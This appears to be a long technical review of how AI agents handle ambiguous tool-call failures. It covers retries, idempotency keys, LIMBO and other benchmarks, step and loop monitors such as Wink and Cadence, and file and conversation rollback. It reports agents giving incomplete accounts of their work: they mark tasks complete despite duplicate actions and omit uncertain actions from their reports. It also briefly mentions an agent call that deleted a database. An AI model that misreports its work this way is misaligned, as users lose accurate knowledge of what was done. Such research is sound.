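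Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry the same call. In Amazon's example, five layers that each try three times put 243 times the normal load on a failing database. An agent adds more layers, because the model may repeat a call that the harness and a client library have already retried. With three attempts at each of those levels, one request becomes 27. Amazon usually advises retrying at only one level.

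Waiting longer before a retry reduces the load on the service but doesn't make the retry safe. Retries are safe for reads, idempotent operations, and requests that the service clearly refused, such as most that return a 429. Amazon's engineers consider other calls with side effects unsafe to retry unless the service can detect repeats. Yet the AWS libraries automatically retry after timeouts and most server errors. If the service can't detect repeats, a library that does this can create a duplicate before any error reaches the model.

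### Why checking first can fail

An obvious precaution is to check whether the action happened before repeating it. Here is how that can go wrong with a billing service that has no way to recognise repeats:

| Time | What happens | Charges so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent requests a charge, which gets stuck in a queue | 0 |
| 10 s | The call times out | 0 |
| 30 s | The agent lists the customer's charges and finds none | 0 |
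| 31 s | The agent requests the charge again, and it succeeds | 1 |
| 90 s | The first request leaves the queue and runs | 2 |

The check at 30 seconds was accurate, but it came too early. Unless the agent checks again after 90 seconds, it will report a single charge.

Li proves that checking can't solve this problem in general. The first proposition compares a world where the original request never runs with one where it runs after a delay δ. The agent sees the same timeout in both, and its checks may lag behind the true state by up to λ. Any method that always completes the task within time T in the first world will always create a duplicate in the second if δ is longer than T + λ.

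The proof compares two worlds. In the first, the agent can complete the task only by resending the request, so it does so by time T. In the second, the original request has had no visible effect by time T, and every check has returned the same result as in the first. The agent therefore resends the request there too, and the original request later runs as well.

An agent can escape this result by sometimes leaving the task unfinished and reporting the uncertainty, or by asking someone who can see what happened to the request. It can also wait, if it knows the longest time a request can stay in flight. If the billing service guaranteed a limit of 120 seconds and its list of charges was always current, the agent could find the first charge by checking at 120 seconds instead of 30. It would have to wait just as long when the request was lost, because it can't tell a lost request from a delayed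 one. Few services document such a limit.

### How one key prevents the second charge

With an idempotency key, the agent could have retried immediately. Suppose it attaches the key `invoice-1842` to both requests. The retry at 31 seconds creates the charge, and the service stores the result under that key. When the first request arrives at 90 seconds, the service finds the key and returns the stored result without creating a second charge.

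Li's second proposition generalises this. It assumes a service that runs the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. If an agent keeps resending with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, the action happens exactly once in all five of the outcomes above. At most one copy of the request can take effect because every copy carries the same key, and at least one does because the agent keeps resending until the service acknowledges the request.

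Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, apply similar reasoning to one decision after a timeout, when a check has found nothing. The table shows how many times the action ends up happening:

| Agent's choice | Original never ran | Original still on its way | Original ran but isn't visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
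| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

They count a retry as justified only if the original key protects it, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later. Retrying with a different key gives the right result in the first column only by luck.

Real services only partly meet the conditions of the second proposition. One reason is that they recognise a repeated request only for a limited time. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the main version of its API may delete a key after 24 hours, after which it treats the same request as new. Chargebee, a subscription billing service, recognises repeats for only 30 minutes. A draft web standard for these keys lets the server choose the period, and *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that the draft gives clients no way to check that their retries fall within that period.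 An agent waiting for a user's approval can easily exceed Chargebee's 30 minutes, and over a weekend it can exceed Stripe's 24 hours too. After 24 hours, Stripe advises developers not to retry with either the old key or a new one, but to look up the charge and contact support if that doesn't settle the matter.

Another limit is that a service may store an error under the idempotency key. If the first request to version 1 of Stripe's API returned a 500, a retry with the same key returns the same 500. This prevents a second charge, but the agent never gets the acknowledgement that the proposition relies on, so it has to find out another way whether the first charge went through. In version 2, Stripe instead tries to complete the failed work.

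The service can also handle the key incorrectly. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that logs decisions about agents' tool calls, saving each log entry and the key's status in separate transactions. In one run, the database crashed just after saving an entry, and the client got a 503. Judging by the code, a retry with the same key would have created a second entry. Saving both in one transaction would prevent the duplicate.

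The key also has to stay the same across attempts. This is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program, because a model may reword an email before sending it again, which would change any key computed from the text. Stripe recommends generating a key for the operation, storing it and sending it with every attempt. AWS adds that an agent delegating part of a task should give the helper its key or one derived from it.

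### The LIMBO experiment

Li used LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for social posts, billing, tickets, email, databases and deployments, to test how agents deal with these situations. The agents did jobs such as announcing a release or rolling out a fix, and LIMBO injected one of twelve kinds of fault at a chosen write. A ledger recorded every action that took effect, so grading didn't depend on a language model's judgement.

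The September 2026 experiment covers 25,930 runs with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models ran in a minimal harness, and some also ran in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). Agents could wait on a simulated clock or ask a human operator, who answered truthfully after 15 simulated minutes.

The table gives the results for the six models that Li classes as frontier models, in the minimal harness:

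| What happened to the write | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It ran, but the agent got a timeout | 0.5% |
| It ran, but the agent got an HTTP 500 | 8% |
| The agent got a timeout, and the write ran 90 seconds after it was sent | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice, and the agent saw a success | 74% |

The frontier models nearly always checked whether a write had taken effect before retrying it, which works when only the reply is missing. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, duplicated 18% of writes after a timeout with a lost reply and 47% after a misleading HTTP 500 error.

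Checking whether a write took effect before retrying it can still produce a duplicate if the first write is still being processed. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post a release announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and posted it again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt, after the agent had reported the task as complete. GPT-6 Astra, given the same task and fault, asked the operator and avoided the duplicate.

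All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed write still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a service whose documentation says how long its listings lag, and they waited for that period to pass. But the listing lag doesn't indicate when a delayed request will run.

Agents created fewer duplicates when they had no way to check whether a write had taken effect. Frontier models duplicated 13% of writes in that case, compared with 28% when they could read an up-to-date list and 31% when the list lagged. Without a list, they usually asked the operator. Li concludes that a check that misses delayed requests is worse than no check, though that depends on having someone to ask. Without an operator, an agent can avoid the duplicate only by leaving the task unfinished.

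The 74% for double delivery probably reflects LIMBO's mix of services more than the models' skill, since the eight models with complete results all scored 74% or 75%. The agent sees only a success and has no failure to respond to, so only an idempotency key sent with the first request can help.

The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate. In 80%, it also listed no action as uncertain, although the report form asked for such a list. Some of these omissions were unavoidable, because the agent had no reason for doubt after a double delivery. After a timeout, however, it could have mentioned that the first attempt might still run.

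### Keys and waiting compared

In LIMBO's standard setup, only billing and one social network accept idempotency keys. Li added an optional key to every write that wasn't already idempotent and changed nothing else. Four models used the keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and their duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for delayed writes and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries.

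Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents misusing idempotency keys. None of the 432 delayed writes that an agent resent with the original key produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these produced duplicates. In two more, the model changed the key, for example by appending `-retry1`, and both produced duplicates. A harness could prevent both mistakes by assigning the key itself.

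Li also had the harness wait a set time before each retry and then check whether the original call had taken effect. The table covers only delayed writes. "Exactly once" means the agent completed the task without a duplicate, and times are in simulated minutes per run.

| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Minutes | Exactly once, delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
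| Agent decides alone | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | 3.8 | – | – |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | – | – | 84% | 49.9 |
| Key available on every write | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

Waiting works very well when the delay is short and known, and in that case it beat keys as the agents used them. When delays varied widely, even an hour's wait wasn't enough, because 18% of the delayed requests took longer. Keys worked about equally well in both cases and added no wait.

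### Automatic retries and guards

In LIMBO, automatic retries by a client library cut the share of runs in which every action took effect exactly once from 72% to 50%, because each lost reply led to a duplicate. The library resent a request up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a rate limit, before anything reached the model. Retrying only after a 429 or a 503 left the results almost unchanged. A harness with no information about a tool should therefore leave timeouts and 500s to the model, unless the call only reads data.

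Li also built a "guard" that checks before each retry, adds keys where the service accepts them, blocks repeats it can't check, and reports unknown outcomes to the model. In the standard setup, the guard raised the exactly-once rate by only 4 percentage points on average. Most of that gain came from the weakest of the four models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which improved from 59% to 76%.

GPT-6 Sol fell from 79% to 76% with the guard. The guard's message stated that it would check before any retry, and the model then asked the operator less often. The model's duplicate rate for delayed writes rose from 50% to 71%, because the guard couldn't detect requests in flight either. When every service accepted idempotency keys, the guard brought the exactly-once rate for the four models to 99%.

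The choice of harness made little difference, with duplicate rates of 26% to 30% in all four. But Li limited every harness to LIMBO's tools and gave them the same opening instructions, which removes some of their usual differences.

All of these services are simulated, and Li chose how long requests were delayed. The percentages measure what agents do once a fault has occurred, not how often they create duplicates in ordinary work. After registering the original analysis, Li planned the tests of waiting and of keys on every write, so those tests are more exploratory than the main results.

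The tasks probably also make agents look more careful than usual, because each one ended with a request that every action happen exactly once, which few users would think to include. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check can resolve, and from 58% to 71% on delayed writes. On the faults that a check can resolve, the frontier models' rate rose only from 4% to 7%, while the weaker models' rate rose from 29% to 51%.

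### What other studies add

Li took the idea of matched worlds from Sun's *Did It Happen?*, a 2026 study in which agents see the same timeout whether or not the call secretly took effect. By Li's account, the five models in that study retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. The frontier models in LIMBO did much better, but the two studies used different models and instructions.

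IdempotencyBench, by Gopnal Swamy, also keeps a hidden ledger, but its agents are scripts instead of language models. It attributes exactly-once behaviour to the software that runs the calls rather than to prompting. LIMBO supports this for delayed and double-delivered writes. When only the reply is missing, though, the model and the prompt both matter a good deal.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper that checks whether an action has happened before retrying it, and sends an idempotency key with each attempt. They ran one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, 300 times on two simulated tasks. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. At the highest fault rate, the agent repeated an action in 72% of runs without the wrapper and 20% of runs with it.

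The comparison makes the wrapper look better than it is, because the prompt for the other runs told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. When Li rebuilt the checking part, it made almost no difference to frontier models, which already check. Mansoor and colleagues also found fewer duplicates when the agent checked and never retried (about 20%) than when it checked and then retried if necessary (about 28%). A weakness of their keys is that a reworded or late retry can get a new one, because each key depends partly on the request's content and the time period it falls in.

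A model can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the original key and a full explanation of the rules, and it retried correctly in all 40 trials. When they added a line labeling a different, invalid key "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried correctly in only 10 trials, used the wrong key in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. When they labeled the same string "Alternative key string" instead, it retried correctly in 39. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, were never misled. The models ran with reasoning turned off, and each trial covered a single decision, so Luna might do better in normal use. But an agent's logs can easily contain keys from other operations, which is another reason for the harness to supply the right one.

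Preventing every duplicate doesn't guarantee that the agent completes the task. In *UndoBench* (2026), every service in 12 test workflows recognised repeated requests, and 960 runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 produced no duplicates. Some runs still failed, for instance because the model's next tool call had empty or unreadable arguments.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, show that the steps an agent takes after a timeout can greatly affect whether it finishes the task safely. Their harness blocked any action that might cause harm, such as a duplicate, under any explanation that fitted the evidence. Given only the evidence, two local models reached a provably safe completion in 9 of 58 runs. When a planning program also recommended the next step, such as checking again or continuing with another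 part of the task, they did so in 30. The planner had a complete list of each request's possible outcomes, including possible delays. A harness calling real services would seldom have such a list.

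## Correcting an agent while it runs

Besides reporting errors, a harness can monitor the whole run and intervene when the agent isn't making progress. The simplest safeguards count steps or repeated calls. More elaborate ones have a second model read the trajectory and advise the agent.

### Step limits and retry handlers

*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of monitors for coding agents, used the default step limits of two open-source harnesses, 150 for mini-swe-agent and 50 for Moatless. A limit can also apply to spending, as in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, or to calls to a particular tool. LangChain can limit model calls and tool calls, but only if the developer sets a number. These limits cap the cost of a stuck run, but they don't help the agent and can cut off a run that would have succeeded.

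Retry handlers respond to individual failures. LangChain's handler repeats the same call without involving the model. By default, it tries twice more, after waits of about one and two seconds, and then passes the error to the model. The *Reflect and Retry* plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) instead sends the failure to the model with guidance and lets it write a new call. It allows three retries per tool by default. If those fail, the Python version raises the original error, while the Go version instructs the model to stop using the tool.

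LangChain's approach suits transient errors, and Google's suits fixable ones. By default, LangChain retries any exception it can't classify, even if the call is unsafe to repeat. Google's plugin by default doesn't catch problems that a tool reports inside an otherwise successful result, although developers can add a check for this.

Claude Code users can set up hooks, which are commands or other actions that run automatically at certain points in a session. A hook can add text to the conversation after a failed call. For example, a team that has moved its tests could use one to supply the new path whenever the old test command fails. This presumably works only if the harness recognises the failure, so a test failure in a command such as `pytest | tail` might not trigger the hook.

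In October 2026, Woo and colleagues looked for controlled evaluations of these handlers and found none.

### How a loop detector works

A loop detector compares each call with earlier ones. The detector in OpenHands, which is on by default, can halt a run when the agent gets the same result from the same action four times, gets an error from the same action three times, or alternates between two actions for six cycles. It also looks for repeated messages without progress and repeated context-limit errors.

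OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, keeps a count of repeated tool calls. The count rises only when the model repeats a call after seeing its result, so five identical calls sent at once count as one. Calls to other tools in between don't reset the count, but a change in the arguments does.

This last rule lets many loops through. Suppose an agent is trying to replace a line of code but keeps guessing its indentation wrong, and every attempt returns "search text not found":

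| Attempt | Indentation in the search text | Streak if the arguments must match | Streak if the results must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four spaces | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | One tab | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Two spaces | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Eight spaces | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | Two tabs | 1 | 5 |

An exact-match rule, which counts only identical calls, misses an agent that calls the same tool several times in a row with different arguments. In Kraishan's experiment, agents did this far more often than they repeated an identical call.

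A Rust library documented in *Module loop_detector* flags five calls to the same tool with different arguments if every result is identical, so it would catch this agent on the fifth attempt. It compares hashes, which are short codes computed from the results. If the error message quoted the search text, each hash would differ and the loop would go undetected again.

OpenRouter addresses this with a setting called `loopKey`, which lets the developer choose which arguments to compare. For a web request, the key can leave out a timestamp that changes every time. For the edit tool, a key containing only the file's path would catch all five attempts, but it would also flag five successful edits to different parts of that file. OpenHands compares the agent's written reasoning along with the command, so it may miss an agent that repeats the same command but rewords its reasoning.

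Detectors can also flag useful repetition. An agent waiting for a build may run the same status command four times and get "still running" each time, and halting it would end a healthy run. OpenRouter therefore lets developers choose a milder response for particular tools, such as only recording the repeat, and can also hand the next turn to a stronger model. Blocking the repeated call is not enough by itself, because the model may keep sending it until the run reaches another limit.

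### Wink's observer

Nanda and colleagues used their list of misbehaviours to build Wink, which corrects Meta's coding agent during a session:

1. Every few steps (five in one of the tests), the harness sends the trajectory so far to an observer model. The agent keeps working in the meantime.
2. The observer decides whether the trajectory shows any of the listed misbehaviours and names the ones it finds.
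3. Wink writes guidance in plain text, usually a few things to do and a few to avoid, using stored instructions for that misbehaviour.
4. After each of the agent's actions, the harness checks whether the observer has replied. If there is guidance, the harness inserts it into the conversation, marked as a system reminder. The user doesn't see it.

In one session, the agent called the shell with the wrong arguments while trying to run tests. Wink sent it an instruction to run `activate.sh` first, and the command then worked.

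Nanda and colleagues used a language model to judge whether agents recovered after an intervention. They gave it the steps before each intervention, the guidance, and the next 15 steps. Recovery meant that the flagged behaviour had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress. By this measure, agents recovered from tool call failures in 91.63% of the 2,604 trajectories with one intervention and 87.92% of the 1,531 with several.

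These rates are probably somewhat too high. When the team checked "tens of trajectories" by hand, the judge's precision was 85.71%, so about one in seven of the cases it marked as recovered had not recovered. Applying that precision to the 91.63% rate would reduce it to about 79%. But the judge also marked unclear cases as not recovered, which lowers the measured rates.

The team then ran a 15-day A/B test with Wink on half of the production traffic. The share of tool calls that failed was 5.29% without Wink and 5.07% with it, a statistically significant relative drop of 4.2%.

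The gap between 92% and 4.2% has two main causes. First, the judge had no untreated group for comparison. Suppose Wink intervenes in 1,000 runs and 916 recover. If 870 would have recovered anyway, the guidance helped only 46. Nanda and colleagues noticed that guidance sometimes arrived after the agent had already recovered, and the judge could easily have counted those runs as successes.

The second is that the A/B test counted every failed call in every session. Wink can't prevent the failures that lead it to intervene, and it doesn't target those that the agent fixes immediately. Its guidance could therefore help a stuck agent a lot and still barely change the overall rate of failed calls.

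The A/B test is much better evidence of what Wink adds. It also found that sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. A 4.3% drop in running time was not statistically significant. None of these measures shows whether the resulting code was correct.

A separate experiment compared Wink with a version that detected misbehaviour but gave no guidance. The detector found a problem in 18.61% of checks without guidance and 15.14% with it. The reported p-value (about 0.00003) overstates the evidence, because the test treated about 8,000 checks as independent when they came from 1,470 trajectories, and one stuck agent could produce several positive checks.

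### Process reward models and advisers

Other systems evaluate each part of a run as it happens. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of research on agents, describes process rewards as scores for the individual steps of a model's reasoning rather than for its final answer. A process reward model produces these scores, which developers can use in training or to spot a bad step during a run.

Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues (2025) used the second approach with coding agents in *When Agents Go Astray*. Their system, SWE-PRM, looks for common inefficiencies, such as redundant exploration, loops of tool calls and failure to finish.

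Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) built a similar adviser for comparison in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*. It read the trajectory and commented every five steps. In one run, the agent found the faulty code at step 10, but the adviser wrongly concluded that it hadn't and told it to keep exploring. The adviser suggested a fix after step 15, but by then the agent had decided to end the run.

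Liu and colleagues argue that a model asked to give advice tends to find a problem whether or not there is one. Their system, LivePlan, therefore uses fixed rules to detect problems, such as the agent submitting a fix without testing it, repeating an action, or spending seven steps in a row on the same phase of the work. LivePlan can ask a stronger model for advice only after these rules detect a problem. For serious problems, it also discards the agent's proposed action before it runs.

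On the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan raised DeepSeek V3's success rate from 21.8% to 34.1%, while the five-step adviser raised it to 28.8%. Both helped the agent solve about the same number of tasks it had failed alone (33 with LivePlan and 35 with the adviser). However, the agent failed 16 tasks with the adviser that it had solved alone, compared with 2 with LivePlan. LivePlan increased the cost per task by about $0.08 on average.

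Chance may account for some of these changes, since 12% to 20% of the tasks had different outcomes in two runs without any monitor. On the tasks with consistent outcomes, DeepSeek V3's gain was 7.2 points, compared with 12.3 on all tasks. The monitor may still have contributed to the larger gain, because a task that an agent sometimes solves is also easier to rescue than one it always fails.

Wang and colleagues' system, Cadence, has a model make both decisions but varies the interval between checks. The first check comes at step 5. If the agent is doing reasonably well, the monitor adds advice and lengthens the interval by two steps, so the second check comes at step 12 and, if the agent is still doing well, the third comes at step 21. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the proposed step, has the agent write another, and resets the interval to five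 steps.

The team compared several monitors on 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the agent, and GPT-5.2 gave the advice in the last three rows:

| Monitor | Solved with mini-swe-agent | Solved with Moatless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 24.0% |
| Fixed rules with prewritten advice | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| LivePlan | 26.7% | 35.3% |
| Advice every five steps | 34.0% | 30.7% |
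| Cadence | 42.3% | 39.7% |

LivePlan performed better than regular advice on Moatless but worse on mini-swe-agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that LivePlan's rules work better with Moatless because its 11 structured tools are easier to classify than free-form shell commands. In each study, the team's own system came first, so neither ranking is neutral.

The changing schedule had little effect on Cadence's success rate. When the monitor checked every five steps instead and could still discard steps, Cadence solved 42.0% of the tasks but used 17% more tokens. The ability to discard steps mattered more, since the success rate fell to 35.0% when the monitor could only give advice.

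Cadence also corrected some tool failures. Two experts judged that the agent would probably have failed in 112 of the runs it solved if the monitor had not helped. In 31 of these runs, the problem was a tool error, such as an edit that silently failed. All but two of the 31 were in mini-swe-agent, where every action is a shell command.

Part of the benefit in both studies probably came from a stronger model helping to solve the task. In one Django bug, Cadence's monitor blocked the agent's submission and specified which of two code paths to change, which is most of the solution. When GPT-5-mini was the agent, Cadence's gain was only 4.7 points. Neither study tested a monitor that was no stronger than its agent, so the results are weak evidence of how much users of the best current models would gain.

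### Attaching a note to a quiet failure

All these monitors look mainly at what the agent does. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) instead checks what the tools return. Its software learns rules from runs in which every tool worked. For example, if a price appears in at least three results from these runs and is always positive, the software adopts the rule that it must be positive. It can also learn that a field takes only certain values, or that one number is always a fixed multiple of another.

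When a result breaks a rule, the software leaves the result in place and attaches a note. The note names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use next, including the one it just called. The agent can ignore the note.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this on 80 hard ToolMaze tasks with quiet failures, using two DeepSeek V4 models and two Qwen 3.7 models. The notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. They also raised the number of tasks MiniMax M3 completed from 5 to 20.

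Nearly all of the measurable benefit came from the list of tools. In a separate test, notes without the list did no better than no notes, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. A list of valid commands also produced most of the gain in Ray and Goyal's text-game experiment. A generic warning worked about as well as naming the broken rule, although the test could have missed a difference of less than about 18 points.

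The method is cheap because it makes no extra model calls. In one comparison, the notes raised the cost by 7% and the completion rate by 15 points. Having a second model review each call before it ran raised the cost by 498% and the completion rate by 3.75 points, a gain within the noise.

The results may not carry over well to coding agents. ToolMaze provides information about substitute tools, which the software can list, but a failed edit or build may have no obvious alternative. The rules also work best on structured data. On faults modelled on real production incidents, the software caught 83% of those in structured values but only 22% of those inside plausible text, the kind of output most shell commands return. It caught about 46% of these faults overall, and the notes did not change how many tasks the agents completed.

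### False alarms, delay and ignored advice

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. In an audit, Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor caught 79.6% of ToolMaze's silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of clean results. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 results were faulty, the monitor would raise about 80 correct alarms and 138 false ones.

False alarms can do harm even when the agent is free to ignore them. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, the agents completed 74 tasks with the monitor and 74 without it, including five in each condition that they failed in the other.

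A monitor with a stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that flags SWE-agent runs when the agent keeps returning to the same states. At the strictest setting, it raised no false alarms and caught 11.3% of failures. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. Most of the runs failed, however, so even random alarms would usually have been correct. In the paper's main test, flagged runs were only 1.02 times as likely to fail as runs in general.

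Some failures trigger no alarm because the agent breaks no rule. This happened in 35 of the 152 tasks that mini-swe-agent failed with LivePlan. The agent worked in an orderly way but changed the wrong code, fixed only part of the problem or wrote a faulty fix. A model that reads the agent's reasoning can catch some of these errors, though the monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested missed most of them.

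Advice can also come too late. Evidence from annotated and restarted runs puts the typical time for repair at between one and six steps, so a check every five steps may miss it. Wink adds to the delay because the agent keeps working while the observer reads. Making the agent wait for the monitor avoids that delay but slows every run. With Cadence, 23 of the 284 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined ended before the first check. When a single call can delete a database, as at PocketOS, advice that arrives after the call can't prevent the loss.

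Nanda and colleagues also examined a sample of Wink's unsuccessful interventions. The agent ignored the guidance in 37% of them and stopped too early in 22%. Another 19% failed because of faults in the editor or tools, which better guidance would do little to fix. Difficult merge conflicts accounted for 11%, and the agent misjudged its own state in the remaining 11%.

With Cadence, agents completely ignored the advice in only 2.8% of the failures examined, but in 39.4% they followed good advice only partly. The two studies may have distinguished differently between ignoring advice and following it badly. The monitor misdiagnosed the bug in 26.8% of the failures and gave faulty or vague instructions in another 22.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a checklist of the problems the monitor has raised and blocking the final submission until the agent has dealt with them. This could help when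 agents follow advice only partly, but it would also delay a correct fix whenever the monitor was wrong.

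## Undoing file changes and other actions

When advice comes too late to stop a harmful call, the harness may still be able to undo its effects by restoring a saved copy of the earlier state or running another action that reverses the damage. It can also hold a risky action until a person or program approves it, which is the only one of the three methods that works for an email.

### Three methods and one example

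Suppose an agent has to remove an old discount feature from a shop's software. It edits `checkout.py`, runs a database migration that drops the `discount` column, and emails customers to say that discounts have ended. The user then finds that the feature was still in use.

To restore a saved state, the harness:

1. saves the state before each step;
2. picks a save from before the mistake;
3. replaces the current state with it.

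This also discards any good work done since the save. With a database, it discards orders that customers placed in the meantime.

To run compensating actions, the harness:

1. records a reversing action for each step, with the data it will need;
2. runs the reversing actions after a failure, newest first.

Reversing individual actions leaves other people's changes alone, but some actions can't be reversed exactly. For example, adding a deleted `discount` column back creates an empty column unless the harness copied the values before the deletion.

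To hold actions back, the harness:

1. records the requested action and tells the agent that it is queued;
2. has a person or a program check the queued actions together;
3. carries them out if they pass, and otherwise discards them.

The drawback is that the harness can't hold back a call when the agent needs its result for the next step. For example, if the agent needs the number of a new support ticket, the call that creates the ticket has to run first.

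| Method | File edit | Dropped column | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a saved state | Reversible if the save includes the file | Reversible if the save includes the database, at the cost of newer data | Not reversible |
| Compensating action | Reversible by writing the old text back | Reversible only with a copy of the values | Not reversible; the agent can only send a correction |
| Hold back | Preventable until approval | Preventable until approval | Preventable until approval |

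In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for building undo into the program that runs an agent's actions. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to review the code beforehand, so a system could let the agent act first if the user can reverse the result. For example, the system could keep a local copy of a deleted email. To use less storage, it could save the state only at certain commit points instead of after every action.

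Some of these reversals are incomplete. Patil and colleagues give deleting a sent Slack message as an example of undo, but a recipient may already have read it. For actions that can't be undone, they propose "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance what the agent can do.

### Checkpoints in coding agents

Several coding agents back up files automatically, but their checkpoints often miss changes made in the shell. Anthropic's *file checkpointing* describes how its Agent SDK, a library for building agents, backs up a file before Claude changes it with the `Write`, `Edit` or `NotebookEdit` tool. Each user prompt that starts a turn is a restore point. Rewinding doesn't undo edits by subagents, or changes made by shell commands such as `sed -i` unless one of the editing tools had changed the same file in the main conversation.

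Anthropic documents the same gap for Claude Code itself. Rewinding undoes direct file edits but not changes made by Bash commands. CodeBuddy Code, another coding agent, doesn't track those changes either, according to CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*. Kiro CLI, a terminal agent from AWS, keeps its checkpoints in a separate "shadow" repository. AWS doesn't list changes made by shell commands as an exception, but the checkpoints exclude files outside the working directory and disappear when the session ends.

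The gap matters because coding agents in SyFI TraceLab's logs run shell commands far more often than they use editing tools, and a shell command such as `rm -rf` can delete entire directories.

### Git and container snapshots

Git can restore a committed file no matter which tool changed it, but the usual commands don't remove new files that Git isn't tracking. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replayed five scripted agent failures and tested whether the task could continue after a rollback. With `git restore` or `git reset`, it could not continue in any of 15 trials, and a median of 73 differences from the original files remained.

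Adding `git clean`, which deletes untracked files, allowed the task to continue in 12 of 15 trials. The other three failed because the agent had changed file permissions that Git doesn't restore. On a real project, `git clean` can delete new files that the user hasn't committed.

A snapshot of a whole container also covers installed packages and files changed by shell commands, but it usually leaves out folders shared with the host machine and databases that run elsewhere.

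*HerAgent* (2026) divides the setup of a project's software environment into blocks and saves a container checkpoint after each block passes its checks. If a block fails, for instance because two package tools have incompatible versions, the agent tries a fix in the running container. HerAgent then adds the fix to the block's script and reruns the whole block from the last clean checkpoint, which shows whether the fix works without leftovers from earlier attempts. If no fix works, or an earlier block appears to be the cause, HerAgent rolls back to an earlier checkpoint.

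### Rolling back the files and the conversation

A rollback can leave the agent's conversation history inconsistent with the files. CodeBuddy lets users restore the code, the conversation or both. If a user restores only the code, the history still includes edits that no longer exist, while restoring only the conversation leaves edits in the folder that the agent has no record of making.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores both the conversation and the project folder. The system saves both each time the harness calls the model, so it also captures file changes made by shell commands. A stuck agent can list the saved points, choose one and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and messages from that point and adds the notes from all abandoned attempts.

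The researchers tested it on 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. After each submission, a program named the first requirement that the agent had not met. A run ended when the agent succeeded or failed on the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows how GPT-5.4 did with the full system and with parts of it switched off:

| What the rewind restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
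| No rewind available | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation, with notes | 87.8% |
| Conversation but not files | 43.9% |
| Files but not conversation | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation, without notes | 51.2% |

Restoring only the conversation was worse than having no rewind, presumably because the files still contained changes the agent no longer knew about. Restoring only the files was about as good as no rewind. The notes also mattered, since an agent that forgets a failed attempt can easily repeat it.

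One task shows why rewinding part of the way can help. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomy files and build a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It repaired the library, but then ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. Without a rewind, the agent made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. When the harness restarted the task from the beginning after each failure, the agent lost its repairs and failed to meet all ten requirements in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and met all ten.

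Much of AgentRewind's average gain came from undoing bad work and did not depend on keeping good work. Restarting from scratch with notes, which discards both, raised GPT-5.4's success rate by 16 points to 78.0%, compared with a 26-point gain for AgentRewind. With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind reached 51.2% and restarting reached 43.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the study's most direct measure of recovery, Zhuang and colleagues also continued 50 failed runs both with and without AgentRewind. The agent completed 30% of them with it and 8% without it, so 35 of the 50 runs still failed even with AgentRewind.

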